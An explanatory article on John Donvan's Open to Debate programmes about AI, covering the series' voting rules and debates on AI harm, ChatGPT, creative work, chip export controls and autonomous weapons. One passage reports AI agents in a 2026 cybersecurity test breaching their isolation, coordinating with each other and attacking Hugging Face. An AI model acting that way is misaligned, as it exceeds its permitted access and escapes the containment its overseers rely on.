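# John Donvan's Open to Debate programmes on the dangers of AI

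## John Donvan, Open to Debate and how its audiences vote

John Donvan is an American journalist who moderates Open to Debate, a series in which experts argue opposite sides of a public question before an audience. He previously worked for ABC News, where he was White House correspondent and reported from Moscow, London, Jerusalem and Amman. Open to Debate lists him as its moderator since 2008. His debates on AI include one on ChatGPT in February 2023 and several live events in 2025 and 2026.

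The investor Robert Rosenkranz founded the series in New York in 2006 as Intelligence Squared U.S., a nonprofit modelled on the British debate company Intelligence Squared. Rosenkranz thought American public argument had become too polarised. Donvan said in a 2026 radio interview, WNYC's *Featuring 'Open to Debate'*, that the hope was that people who listened to the other side would find it had real reasons for its position. In April 2023 Intelligence Squared U.S. (2023) announced its new name, Open to Debate. Clea Conner, then its chief executive, told Reason magazine that the organisation had moved from live events to mainly digital programmes around the time of the pandemic and wanted a name that was also "a call to action".

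Readers need four terms to follow the debates on AI. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a war or pandemic, short of extinction. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best people at nearly every intellectual task. A person can fear one of these without the others. For example, terrorists could use AI to start a pandemic, which would be a catastrophe even though people controlled the AI throughout. None of the AI debates that Donvan listed on WNYC was about human extinction.

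### Formats and votes

The series is best known for the Oxford-style debate, in which two teams of two argue for and against a motion, the statement or question in dispute. Open to Debate's *What Is The Oxford-Style Debate Format?* describes an evening of opening remarks, a discussion led by the moderator, audience questions, and closing remarks of two minutes each. The series also holds one-against-one debates, titled "Agree to Disagree", such as the one between the economist Daron Acemoglu and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution (Open to Debate, 2022). Other episodes are interviews, such as Donvan's Open to Debate session with Bo Seo, a former world debating champion.

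The organisation's guide describes an audience vote only in Oxford-style debates. It gives no voting rule for one-against-one debates, and an interview has no motion to vote on. Donvan told WNYC that the series tried going without the Oxford-style vote for a while, largely because the pandemic had left the halls empty, and brought it back because the debates had lost some of their energy.

Where there is a vote, it works like this:

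1. Before the arguments begin, each member of the audience votes for the motion, against it, or undecided. In the theatres of the 2010s they did this on a keypad at their seat.
2. The organisers hold the result back until the end.
3. After the closing remarks, the audience votes again on the same motion.
4. For each side, the organisers subtract the first percentage from the second. This change is the side's swing, and the side with the better swing wins.

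On stage in 2016, Donvan told the audience that the winner would depend on "the difference between the two votes in percentage point terms". A year earlier, in *How Does a Debate Moderator Work?*, he had explained to the Slate writer Aisha Harris (2015) that people arrive with opinions, so a single vote at the end would mostly record what they already thought. With the first vote as a baseline, a team can start behind, finish behind and still win if it picks up more undecided voters than its opponents.

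Many results are close. *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* (2016) covers all 108 debates the series held between September 2006 and September 2015. In 30% of them, the two sides' swings differed by less than ten points.

### "Don't Trust the Promise of Artificial Intelligence"

The 2016 debate on AI is a good example of the rule. It took place on March 9 at the 92nd Street Y in New York, the same week that a Google program beat a champion at the board game Go. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research and a pioneer of virtual reality, argued for the motion with Andrew Keen, an internet entrepreneur and author of *The Internet Is Not the Answer*. Their opponents were Martine Rothblatt, who founded Sirius Satellite Radio and ran the biotechnology company United Therapeutics, and James Hughes, a sociologist who directed the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

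Lanier argued that people give up control when they pretend that a machine is a creature. Neither he nor Keen argued that AI would escape human control through its own intelligence. If a drone killed the wrong people, Lanier did not care whether an intelligent algorithm had chosen badly or the drone had malfunctioned. Either way, he thought the useful question was whether people can use the machines they design "responsibly, and with intention". Once the public blames the machine, its makers are no longer held responsible. He did think that armed, self-replicating drones were already within reach, and joked that a week's workshop might be enough to build them. He considered such drones terrible engineering, and the question of whether they were "alive" a distraction.

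Keen's worry about control was about who would own the technology. He said that it was moving faster than politics or culture could follow, and that it would belong to companies pursuing profit and monopoly, such as Google, Facebook and Amazon.

Rothblatt answered that hundreds of millions of users would choose friendly AI and stamp out the rest, just as people stop buying cars whose brakes fail or stoves that explode. She allowed that some bad AI would exist, but expected the work to take decades and thought there was time to get it right. She also expected millions of independent programmers to build AI from open-source software, which Keen dismissed as an ideological dream. Her argument is strongest for faults that a buyer notices, and much weaker where a product pleases its user but harms somebody else, or where the first serious failure is too large to learn from.

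Hughes argued that control was a political matter. AI could displace routine labour, but it would not determine whether a country taxed the rich or was a democracy. As he kept saying, "that is on us". He also argued that pessimism in free countries would do nothing to restrain China or North Korea.

The debate came closest to discussing superintelligence when a man in the audience asked what would protect people once a computer was smarter than they were and could replicate itself. Neither Rothblatt nor Lanier explained how anyone would stop such a machine. Rothblatt called the division between humans and such machines false, because a truly intelligent AI would have to be as human as we are. Lanier compared AI to markets, which already do things that no planner can, and which he said people should treat as tools rather than as a religion.

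Donvan then quoted to Keen the entrepreneur Elon Musk's remark that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and asked whether that kind of danger could be dismissed. Keen called it absurd to think that robots would become conscious in the next five or ten years. He granted that it was not impossible, but thought the subject "an unhealthy part of the debate" because it was so speculative. Hughes agreed, saying that a catastrophic AI was a remote possibility and that the way to prepare for it was through cyber security, including the ability to turn off parts of the internet.

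Open to Debate gives these figures in its transcript, except for the last undecided share, which is what the other two leave over:

| | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| For (don't trust) | 30% | 59% | +29 |
| Against (trust) | 41% | 30% | −11 |
| Undecided | 29% | 11% | −18 |

Lanier and Keen won easily. The 59% who sided with them endorsed distrust of the promises that enthusiasts make for AI, after a debate mostly about jobs, ownership and the nature of minds. The vote is not evidence that New Yorkers feared extinction in 2016, because the winning side spent part of its time playing that fear down.

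### What a swing can and cannot show

If the same people voted both times, at least 29 in every hundred must have moved to the winning side. More may have changed their votes, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. The organisation overlooks this in its own guide to the format, where it infers from a rise in opposition to a motion on globalisation, from 45% to 61%, that 16% of the audience had changed their minds. The 16 points are the net gain, and the totals alone give no useful upper limit on how many people switched.

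The totals also don't show where the new votes came from. Undecided voters can choose either side, and a side can gain from them while losing its own supporters. *Winning a Debate*, an analysis of 88 debates in the series, therefore uses records of individual switches, which the organisers have kept since 2012. In six debates, the official winner persuaded smaller proportions of the available voters than the loser did. One was a 2018 debate on whether safe spaces are dangerous. The side in favour started with 57% of the vote and the side against with 25%. The side in favour persuaded 44% of its opponents' supporters to switch, lost only 26% of its own, and did better among the undecided. It still lost the debate because it had started with so many more supporters that losing 26% of them outweighed gaining 44% of its opponents'.

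A side that starts with less support has more people left to convert. The economist Robin Hanson entered the results of the first 27 debates in a spreadsheet and reported, in Overcoming Bias' *Why Refuse To Debate*, that the side with less support at the start almost always gained. That is odd if the teams are equally good, because their gains and losses should then average out to zero, as the economist Alex Tabarrok pointed out in Marginal Revolution's *Debating Economics* (2009). Hanson guessed that giving a view half of a long, prominent event makes it seem more equal to its rival, whatever its advocates say.

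This probably explains some of the 2016 result, although Lanier and Keen started only 11 points behind. The political scientist Lee Drutman studied 119 of the debates in an article on Open to Debate's site. He found that the tendency to move away from popular positions was strongest on science and technology, where audiences may know least and have few party loyalties to guide them. Drutman excluded undecided votes and measured each side's share of the rest. By that measure, the median shift towards the winner was 15.3 points on science and technology and 7.6 on politics. The same calculation gives a shift of about 24 points for the 2016 debate, which is large even for a debate on science and technology.

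Confusion may explain part of it. An audience member who wrote about the evening for IEET, the institute that Hughes directed, remembered people struggling with the double negative, because to vote for AI they had to vote against not trusting it. Some may have pressed the wrong key the first time and the right one the second. The writer had wanted the other side to win, so the account should be treated with caution, but Donvan also warned the hall twice about the wording. Voters can also cheat. Harris admitted to Donvan that she and her friends always registered as undecided at the start so that their final votes would count as a gain for whichever side they preferred. He said this depressed him, but that he assumed too few people did it to matter.

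The audiences are also self-selected, and *Winning on the Merits* (2017), a study of the same series, cautions that they are more educated than audiences for public debates generally. Matsakis (2016), in *How to Turn NPR Fans Into Artificial Intelligence Cynics*, described the crowd at the AI debate as largely white and middle-aged. A swing shows which team did better with the people in the room. Donvan similarly tells losing debaters that the result belongs to "a particular audience on a particular night".

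### The 32% figure

Open to Debate says on its site that an average of 32% of its audience change their minds after hearing a debate, and its publicist repeats the claim in Shore Fire's *Open to Debate*. Neither explains how the organisation got the figure, and other accounts differ. According to the 2023 press release, 32% changed their minds "from one side to the other", which, read strictly, excludes everyone who began undecided. In PCMA's *How to Use Debate to Boost Audience Engagement*, an article for event planners, Conner said that on average 47% had shifted their opinion and "another" 39% had changed sides. On WNYC, Donvan said "up to a third", which sounds more like a maximum than an average.

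The individual voting records would settle the matter. Without a published method, it is unclear whether moving from undecided to one side counts as a changed mind, or which debates went into the average. The 32% is also different from a swing. If a third of the audience switched sides, in equal numbers each way, the swing would be zero.

### How Donvan sees the job

Donvan told WNYC that the goal "wasn't to change minds so much" as to get people to listen to a side they might never have heard. He likes debates that come down to a trade-off and dislikes it when people treat opponents as having bad character. He also thinks competition keeps debaters honest, because someone with an opponent on stage has to "bring reality" or lose.

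He was more practical with Harris. He spent about 25 hours in the week before a debate reading the debaters' recent work and watching videos of them, partly to learn their speech rhythms so he would know when to interrupt. He described moderating as close listening combined with "the art of interruption". If one debater talks for five minutes, the other side is owed five, and a minor point can take up twenty. So he cut people off after a minute or so, asked them to explain jargon, and scolded anyone who made a personal attack. Once, when two debaters on Palestinian statehood kept shouting, he left his lectern, walked to the front of the stage and raised his arms until they stopped.

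In *I'm Breaking My Neutrality*, a fundraising letter, Donvan called himself "the ref who makes sure the debaters get a fair shake". He broke his neutrality only on the value of debate itself and took no side on any issue. He told Harris that he would vote undecided at the start of almost any debate, because he might hear something he had never considered.

Donvan states no view on AI risk in the letter or in either interview. On WNYC he said that the series explores AI a lot, but he did not say how dangerous he thinks it is. His question about Musk's demon does not reveal his view either, because Keen and Lanier had left that danger out of their case, and a moderator who wants the audience to hear the whole argument has reason to ask about it whatever he believes.

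## Debates on whether AI does more harm than good, 2022 to 2024

On September 2, 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Donvan asked two guests, "Will artificial intelligence do more harm than good?" Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, answered yes, and Darrell West, who directed governance studies at the Brookings Institution, answered no. But they agreed on so much that Acemoglu joked about making the programme less interesting.

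### Acemoglu and West, September 2022

Acemoglu argued that AI "on its current path" does more harm than good. In the transcript from Open to Debate (2022), his main worry is who controls data, because large companies and governments such as China's were already powerful and more data would give them more power. He said that AI in practice meant online advertising, surveillance and automation, and that all three deepened inequality.

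Acemoglu spoke most about automation. For four decades, companies had used robots and software to take over tasks from factory and office workers, and he had found in his own research that this was a major cause of inequality and stagnant wages. He thought AI was continuing the trend. He said technology could also give workers new abilities, and cited West's example of farmers and fishers in poor countries using mobile phones to reach wider markets. He called the example brilliant and said it supported his own case, because the phones gave fishermen better information without replacing them.

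West argued that new technologies nearly always cause trouble and that people then control them through law. Cars were dangerous until seat belts and airbags cut the death rate. For decades the United States had left the big decisions about technology to private companies, but he saw a backlash turning into legislation. California had passed a privacy law, and the state is so large that companies can't build one AI for California and another for Utah. West accepted that AI was driving inequality but thought low taxes on rich companies and weak social welfare mattered more. He pointed out that America had become more equal between 1945 and the 1970s.

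Acemoglu's best reply was that such corrections take a long time. In the Middle Ages, lords and religious authorities monopolised the improved mills and for centuries charged peasants exorbitant prices to use them. Britain's first textile factories brought lower wages, longer days and worse conditions, and he said that things took more than a hundred years to start improving. He added that taking the correction for granted makes it less likely.

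West answered that he didn't consider it automatic either. His best point was that the opposite mistake, blaming technology for everything, leads people to conclude that it is too powerful for them to do anything about, so they don't press for better laws. By this stage the two men differed mainly in how much they expected of American politics. Acemoglu hoped for a complete change in how companies use digital tools but didn't think it likely.

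Neither Acemoglu nor West brought up extinction or loss of control, but Donvan raised the subject twice. The first time, he read out an answer to the debate's question from an Anthropic AI model. It predicted a net benefit but mentioned "existential risks associated with advanced AI, such as the control problem", which is the problem of keeping such systems under human control. Acemoglu asked whether West had written the answer, and West said he completely agreed with it. Neither addressed the part about existential risk.

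Later Donvan asked about Elon Musk's warnings that a conscious AI might want people out of the way. He introduced this as science fiction that he guessed neither guest took seriously, which made it easy to dismiss. West said that Musk was "completely wrong". He said that AI could do one thing well but that it was hard to build an algorithm that was good at ten different things, and that superintelligent robots might be something to worry about in 500 years. Acemoglu, who had said earlier that human-level AI might arrive in 200 years, agreed "300%". He saw no feasible path from existing AI to superintelligence, and thought that talk of it made people less alert to the harms already happening.

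These timelines now look too long. ChatGPT could already do several things, including writing essays, explaining jokes and producing computer code. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. That isn't superintelligence in every field, but it makes a wait of 200 or 500 years very hard to defend. Acemoglu's argument about distraction could survive without his timeline, since public attention is limited whatever AI can do, but it is weaker if the thing distracting people is close.

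West's forecast about law was more accurate. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's market access and fine its provider, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. Both governments West had named therefore acted within four years. But these rules mostly concern the safety of AI models and do little about wages or the advertising business, which Acemoglu cared about most.

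Open to Debate published no audience vote for this debate.

### Marcus and Teare on ChatGPT, February 2023

By the following February, ChatGPT had become famous, and the series asked the same question only about ChatGPT, which runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Donvan moderated Open to Debate's *Will ChatGPT Do More Harm Than Good?* (2023), released on February 24, in which Gary Marcus answered yes and Keith Teare answered no. Marcus is a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University who founded a machine-learning company in 2014 and co-wrote *Rebooting AI*. Teare is an entrepreneur who runs the investment company SignalRank and writes a technology newsletter.

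Open to Debate had previewed both cases in an email to subscribers, written as though by ChatGPT. Marcus was to argue that the chatbot could generate racist and sexist language and help people spread disinformation. Teare was to argue that the chatbot's ability to process huge amounts of data could help solve problems in healthcare and the environment.

Marcus complained that ChatGPT confabulates, producing false statements as fluently as true ones. Viewers who commented under Open to Debate's video understood him to be arguing that it would give terrible medical advice, and that people would mistake a giant experiment for a finished, safe product. One viewer objected that friends and medical websites give bad advice too, and that people should check everything they read online anyway. This is a fair objection to part of the case, because a tool that is often wrong can still do more good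 than harm if people would otherwise have consulted something worse.

Marcus's answer, which Donvan put to Teare during the debate, was that ChatGPT's tone is calm, logical and authoritative, so users may not feel any need to double-check. People know roughly how far to trust a friend's opinion about a rash, but they had much less basis for judging a chatbot that sounded equally sure of everything.

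According to a viewer who transcribed the exchange, Teare replied "I think that's correct" and said he wouldn't use ChatGPT to analyse the news or to write an essay on Hobbes and Locke. He argued that people are clever enough to tell good uses from bad ones. He had still made a large concession. Teare knew which jobs to keep away from ChatGPT because he worked in technology, but Marcus was worried about the people who didn't know.

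Marcus thought that ChatGPT threatened democracy because people could use it to produce misinformation quickly and effectively. He made a related point about fake audio in Aventine's *How AI Will Turbocharge Misinformation*, a podcast episode that opens with a fabricated recording of President Biden announcing a military draft.

Teare compared the charge to the claim that people with right-wing views are a threat to democracy. He said people who make either claim assume that democracy can't cope with a wide range of opinion, including conspiracy theories and lies, though it has always had to. As an example, he cited an online theory, based on his past as a left-wing student activist, that his whole business career is a secret attempt at revolution. He said ChatGPT had learned from everything people had written, good and bad, and that if democracy was in danger, people were the cause.

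The example doesn't address Marcus's concern, because somebody had to make up the rumour about Teare by hand and it stayed in an obscure corner of the internet. Marcus was worried about what happens when anyone can produce thousands of plausible rumours for almost nothing. Another viewer raised an objection that Teare's story doesn't answer either. The viewer argued that democracies are resilient because many people work constantly to establish what is true, and that a tool like this gives them more work. Teare would need evidence that these people can keep up, and Marcus would need evidence that making falsehoods easier to produce changes what people believe, and not just how many falsehoods there are.

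Teare put his trust in users. Two viewers complained that the debate had left out the companies. One said nobody had mentioned that Microsoft owned ChatGPT, though Microsoft was actually an investor in OpenAI, which owned it. The other said nobody had asked who decides what ChatGPT may say. If they were right, the discussion no longer covered the question that had mattered most to Acemoglu five months earlier, which was who controls AI.

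Much of the argument depends on whether the errors would disappear as the technology improved. Marcus was sceptical about AI's promise in general, and explained in an interview with Lux Capital, a venture capital firm, why he thought it would not be "a universal solvent" for human problems. Some audience members were more hopeful. One predicted that language models would overcome their faults long before they threatened democracy, and another expected later versions to cite sources.

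### How the reliability argument looks in late 2026

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures something very close to Marcus's complaint. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of a model's failures on factual questions in which the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. In November 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

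A rate of 59% means that Astra guesses at 59 of every hundred questions it can't answer correctly and declines the other 41. It doesn't mean that 59% of Astra's answers are wrong, and a model that knows a great deal could have a high rate but make few mistakes overall. A low rate doesn't guarantee that a model is useful, because it may decline too readily.

Marcus was right that this was a serious problem. Nearly four years later, two of the best models still produce a guess at least half the time when they lack the information, and users can't easily tell those guesses from other answers. But 4% is low enough to show that not every large language model has this fault. So the hopeful viewers were also partly right, although progress has taken years and some leading companies have made much less than others.

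The argument about democracy is harder to judge, because nobody can rerun the same elections without chatbots. Teare still thinks that what matters is what people do with AI. On a later podcast with Andrew Keen, who had argued for distrusting AI in the 2016 debate, Teare rejected the notion of an "AI in itself". In that episode, *Can Keith Teare Convince Jonathan Rauch That AI Is Benign?*, Rauch, a Brookings scholar, tried to find out why Teare is almost alone in thinking AI harmless.

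Open to Debate published no vote on its ChatGPT debate. Most of the roughly twenty comments under the video favour Marcus ("Gary wins this debate hands down"), but that is a small number, and commenters are not a fair sample of an audience.

### The open letters and the Munk Debate

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) reports that in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, called on AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It adds that more than 30,000 people signed. A second statement that year urged world leaders to take the risk of extinction from AI seriously. The Battle of Ideas festival noted, when it held its own discussion of the subject, that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were among the signatories.

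On June 22, 2023, the Canadian series Munk Debates debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" at a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. Rudyard Griffiths, not Donvan, moderated. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) lists Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark in favour, with Yann LeCun of Meta and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute against. Most of the audience backed the motion, and only 3 percent changed their opinions by the end, according to The Hub's *AI poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates crowd* (2023). That 3 percent is probably the net change between two votes. The Hub also reported in its headline that a few people were "persuaded otherwise", so the swing seems to have been away from the motion. If so, LeCun and Mitchell would have won under Open to Debate's rule, which declares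 the side with the better swing the winner.

Donvan's series turned to other subjects. The episodes that Open to Debate lists from August 2023 to May 2024 include motions on free will, marijuana, TikTok and Taylor Swift's fortune, but none on extinction, superintelligence, a pause in AI development or AI regulation. Only one episode title from those months mentions AI.

### "Will AI Kill the Future of the Creative Arts?"

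In that episode, released on December 8, 2023, Donvan told listeners that Meta was using every word of his book on the history of autism to help train a language model. He had found the book on a list of about 170,000 after reading an article in The Atlantic, and said he was "still working through how I feel about all of this".

Jonathan Taplin, Bob Dylan's former tour manager and the producer of Martin Scorsese's *Mean Streets*, answered yes in Open to Debate's *Will AI Kill the Future of the Creative Arts?* (2023). He began with his friend Levon Helm, the drummer of The Band, who lived well on royalties until people started sharing music free on Napster in 2000. Helm got throat cancer that same year and had no money for treatment. Taplin thought AI companies were doing the same thing. Getty Images had sued Stability AI for using 12 million of its photographs without permission. He expected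 only the largest companies to control the technology because it needs so much computing power.

Taplin said screenwriters would lose work because a studio could feed all its old screenplays into a model and pay someone to write a three-paragraph prompt, instead of paying $750,000 for a first draft that takes nine months. Studios also wanted to scan an actor's body once, for $750, and own the scan for ever, so that they could fill the background of every scene without hiring extras. Many actors get their first line, and with it their union card, while working as extras, so Taplin said the scans would cut off this route into the profession.

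Rebecca Fiebrink, a professor of creative computing at the University of the Arts London, answered no. She said people had predicted the death of art before, as in 1839, when the painter Paul Delaroche saw an early photograph and declared painting dead, and that painting arguably became more interesting afterwards. She had built tools that let disabled children play music with whatever movements they found comfortable, and she said AI could also help a novice without a budget mix a recording. Taplin called that nonsense, saying mixing is the most subjective part of making a record. Fiebrink replied that she was talking about beginners and had never suggested replacing experts.

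Her answer to his point about extras was weaker. She conceded that some jobs were under threat and proposed stronger labour protections, a right for artists to keep their work out of training data, and payment for those who allow it in. This was close to West's position the year before, that the harms are real and policy can deal with them. Taplin said that the two of them agreed far more than they disagreed, and that his main concern was artists sinking into poverty.

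They also agreed that AI would never make great art by itself. Taplin went further and said that AI "can't really conceive of original ideas" and only remixes what already exists. The Navier–Stokes solution is strong evidence against that as a general claim, though it doesn't show that a model could write a good Dylan song. Most of Taplin's case doesn't depend on this point, because a studio will replace a screenwriter with something mediocre if it is cheap enough.

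### Riyadh, October 2024

The series returned to AI at the Future Investment Initiative, a members-only conference in Saudi Arabia, where it recorded five debates. Open to Debate (2024) lists Donvan, its chief executive Clea Conner and Edie Lush as the moderators, but does not specify who moderated which debate. The advertising executive Martin Sorrell and Xenia Wickett debated "Will AI Change the Nature of Truth?", which returned to Marcus's subject. Jacques Attali and the investor Christian Angermayer debated "Is It Time to Give More Power to Tech Companies?", which of the five was closest to the question of who should control AI.

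Another programme was about whether AI-generated entertainment would replace human creativity. Its four debaters were Tom Graham of the AI company Metaphysic, Robert Simonds of STX Entertainment, Yat Siu of Animoca Brands and Claude Grunitzky of The Equity Alliance. All four ran companies or investment firms, so the panel included no one from the unions of the screenwriters and extras whose jobs had worried Taplin. Open to Debate announced no votes for any of the five programmes.

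## Debates on weapons, China and work, 2025 and 2026

Donvan's AI debates in 2025 and the first half of 2026 were about chip exports to China, weapons, jobs and whether investors had overpaid for AI companies. None had a motion on human extinction, superintelligence, or a ban or pause on AI development, and neither did any other episode that Open to Debate listed between the summer of 2025 and mid-June 2026. The Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (2026) that public attention to AI risk surged in September 2026.

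A few other episodes were on related subjects. In November 2025 Donvan moderated a debate on effective altruism, a movement whose donors have paid for much of the research on existential risk from AI. Open to Debate presented it as a dispute about charity. The philosopher Peter Singer defended the movement's use of data to choose causes, and Alice Crary argued that it overlooks what is hard to measure. In October 2025 Xenia Wickett moderated "Will the Future Be Abundant?". The organisers gave inequality, a collapse of globalisation and climate change as the reasons for pessimism, and did not include AI. The series also included a debate on whether dating an AI could be better than dating a human.

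Open to Debate's *Will the AI Bubble Burst?* came out on April 16, 2026. Donvan moderated, Ryan Cummings of Stanford argued yes, and the venture capitalist Magnus Grimeland argued no. They debated whether profits would ever justify the money going into AI. The organisers' summary includes nothing about loss of control or extinction.

Control did come up in the debates on chips and weapons. Politico reported an audience vote at the jobs debate, but Open to Debate mentioned none in its write-ups of the other three.

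### Chips and the race with China

Since 2022, the United States has restricted the sale to China of the advanced chips used to train and run AI. On May 14, 2025, Donvan moderated Open to Debate's *Can the U.S. Outpace China in AI Through Chip Controls?*, a debate at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore on whether the restrictions would work. That same week, the Trump administration cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of export limits that was about to take effect.

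Lindsay Gorman, who runs the technology programme at the German Marshall Fund, and Will Hurd, a former congressman and CIA officer, argued yes. Gorman said that the United States and its allies control chip-making technology that China can't easily copy, and that slowing China down gives them time to take the lead. She also wanted that lead for a political reason. She asked who in the hall had questioned a chatbot about Xi Jinping or Tiananmen Square, and said the chatbot would suggest talking about something else. She was almost certainly talking about the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, although the organisers' newsletter identifies it as ChatGPT.

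Her best evidence was a complaint from DeepSeek's chief executive. According to IT Brief New Zealand, she quoted him as saying that money had never been the company's problem: "Bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." In the same quotation, he said that it took twice the power to get the same results.

Susan Thornton, a former diplomat at Yale Law School's China centre, drew the opposite conclusion from DeepSeek. The Debrief's account of the evening, *Can the U.S. Outpace China in AI and Stop a Chip War*, quotes her as saying that the controls had "massively incentivized" Chinese companies to find ways around them. Her debating partner Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said that nobody had ever clearly stated what the controls were for, and that most experts thought Chinese companies were only three months behind. Thornton also warned that American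 companies would give up a third of the technology market, and that relations would suffer both with China and with allies that don't see China as an enemy.

Gorman and Thornton could both be right about DeepSeek. A company that learns to do more with fewer chips would do better still with more of them, so DeepSeek's ingenuity doesn't show that the controls failed. Judging the controls requires knowing how far ahead China would have been without them, which Triolo's figure of three months doesn't measure.

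Later evidence is mixed, but on the whole I̶t̶ favours Gorman on the importance of chips.

 

Chinese labs have stayed close to the front. The title of a July 2026 episode of CSIS's *The AI Policy Podcast* included "Kimi K3's 'DeepSeek Moment'", a reference to a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. But Chinese AI companies had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, which the export controls didn't prevent. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to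 double, to a year or more, if it loses access to these rented chips entirely.

Four years into the controls, a leading Chinese lab still depended on American chips. Thornton was right that Chinese companies would find ways around the rules, but renting restricted chips is not the same as learning to do without them. Even so, the delay Moonshot fears is about six months per release, and a lead of that size is worth having only if the leader does something useful with it.

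### Who would control the winner's AI?

Hurd wanted America to lead because of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. He described it as "really powerful AI that's gonna be hard for a human to control" and said getting there first would be an enormous advantage. He said America might not get it right, but he was certain the Chinese government wouldn't.

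This argument has a gap, because if AGI is hard to control, building it first helps only a country that has also learned to control it. Hurd compared AI to nuclear fission, but a bomb doesn't act on its own, and the American monopoly on the bomb lasted just four years. Open to Debate summarised a better version, in which chip controls give the United States "breathing room to advance AI safely". That could work if American companies spend the extra months on safety rather than on staying ahead of one another.

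Events since then give some reason for doubt. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had been communicating with each other, and that about 700 joined the attack. This was a containment failure rather than a lasting loss of control, but it happened at one of the American companies Hurd wanted to win.

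Triolo and Thornton thought the race made AI harder to control. Triolo said the chip controls had so far prevented any real collaboration between the two countries on AI safety, just as AGI was coming within reach. Thornton asked who would stop AI "from inflicting major damage on humanity" if the two biggest AI powers couldn't agree on how to control it. Both also worried about Taiwan, which lies a hundred miles off the Chinese coast and makes the chips both countries need. The controls had drawn attention to the island, and Triolo said this raised the risk of a war there.

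Hurd wanted the two countries to be "frenemies", working together where they could and competing elsewhere under agreed rules, but he said that a government that breaks the rules can't be trusted. This is a serious problem for Thornton, because an agreement on dangerous AI is of little use if neither side can check that the other is keeping it.

Triolo's claim that controls prevent cooperation has held up less well. In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Two months later it tightened the chip rules. The controls evidently didn't prevent talks, though talks are far less than the "real collaboration" Triolo had in mind.

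Three of the four debaters talked about controlling very powerful AI, and Thornton came closest to the idea of a catastrophe for all of humanity. Nobody mentions extinction in the remarks quoted by Open to Debate's newsletter and The Debrief, and neither quotes a question from Donvan on the subject.

### Who decides to kill

On September 15, 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) in New York, Donvan moderated a debate about a more limited kind of control, over the decision to kill in war. Open to Debate released it on October 3 as *Wartime Kill Switch* (2025). Elliot Ackerman, a bestselling author and former Marine Raider and CIA officer, argued that humans should make that decision. His partner was Laura Walker McDonald, an adviser on new technologies at the International Committee of the Red Cross. Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania and a fellow at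 CFR, and Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argued for AI.

The title was confusing, because a kill switch is a device for shutting a machine down. The series repeated the episode in spring 2026 as "Wartime Kill Decisions", which is a better description.

The two sides were also closer than "human or AI" suggests. According to *How Should A.I. Be Used in Warfare?* by Shore Fire Media, the organisers' publicist, one side wanted people to pilot weapons remotely and stay in control throughout, while the other would let AI carry out a mission in real time "if activated by a human". Both would have a person make the initial decision, but they disagreed about whether a person must stay in control in the minutes or hours afterwards, when a bus might drive into the target area or a soldier might try to surrender.

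Accountability is the main argument for keeping a person in control until impact. If a pilot fires on a wedding party, investigators can ask him what he saw and why he fired. If the weapon picked the target, the officer who launched it can blame the software, and the manufacturer can blame the officer. The law could hold the officer responsible for whatever the weapon does, as Lanier's 2016 argument about drones would imply, but it seems unfair to punish someone for a choice he couldn't foresee. If the law excuses him for that reason, nobody is responsible.

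The first argument for AI weapons is speed. A person who has to approve every shot may be too slow against a large number of incoming drones, and a remotely piloted weapon needs a radio link that an enemy can jam. This argument is much stronger for defence against missiles and drones than for attacks on people, where there is often time to look again. But if both armies use weapons that react within seconds, a mistaken shot could start a long exchange of fire before any commander understands what has happened.

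Horowitz and Shanahan's side could also appeal to human error. In the organisers' summary, AI offers precision and "emotionless calculation", and could in some cases be more humane than the cruder methods of the past. Frightened, tired and angry soldiers do kill people by mistake, so it would be wrong to compare AI with a perfect human decision. But the comparison should include how errors spread, because a fault in widely used software, unlike one soldier's exhaustion, could produce the same mistake in thousands of weapons at once. McDonald and Ackerman's side could add that moral reasoning and empathy sometimes lead a soldier to hold fire when the rules would allow a shot.

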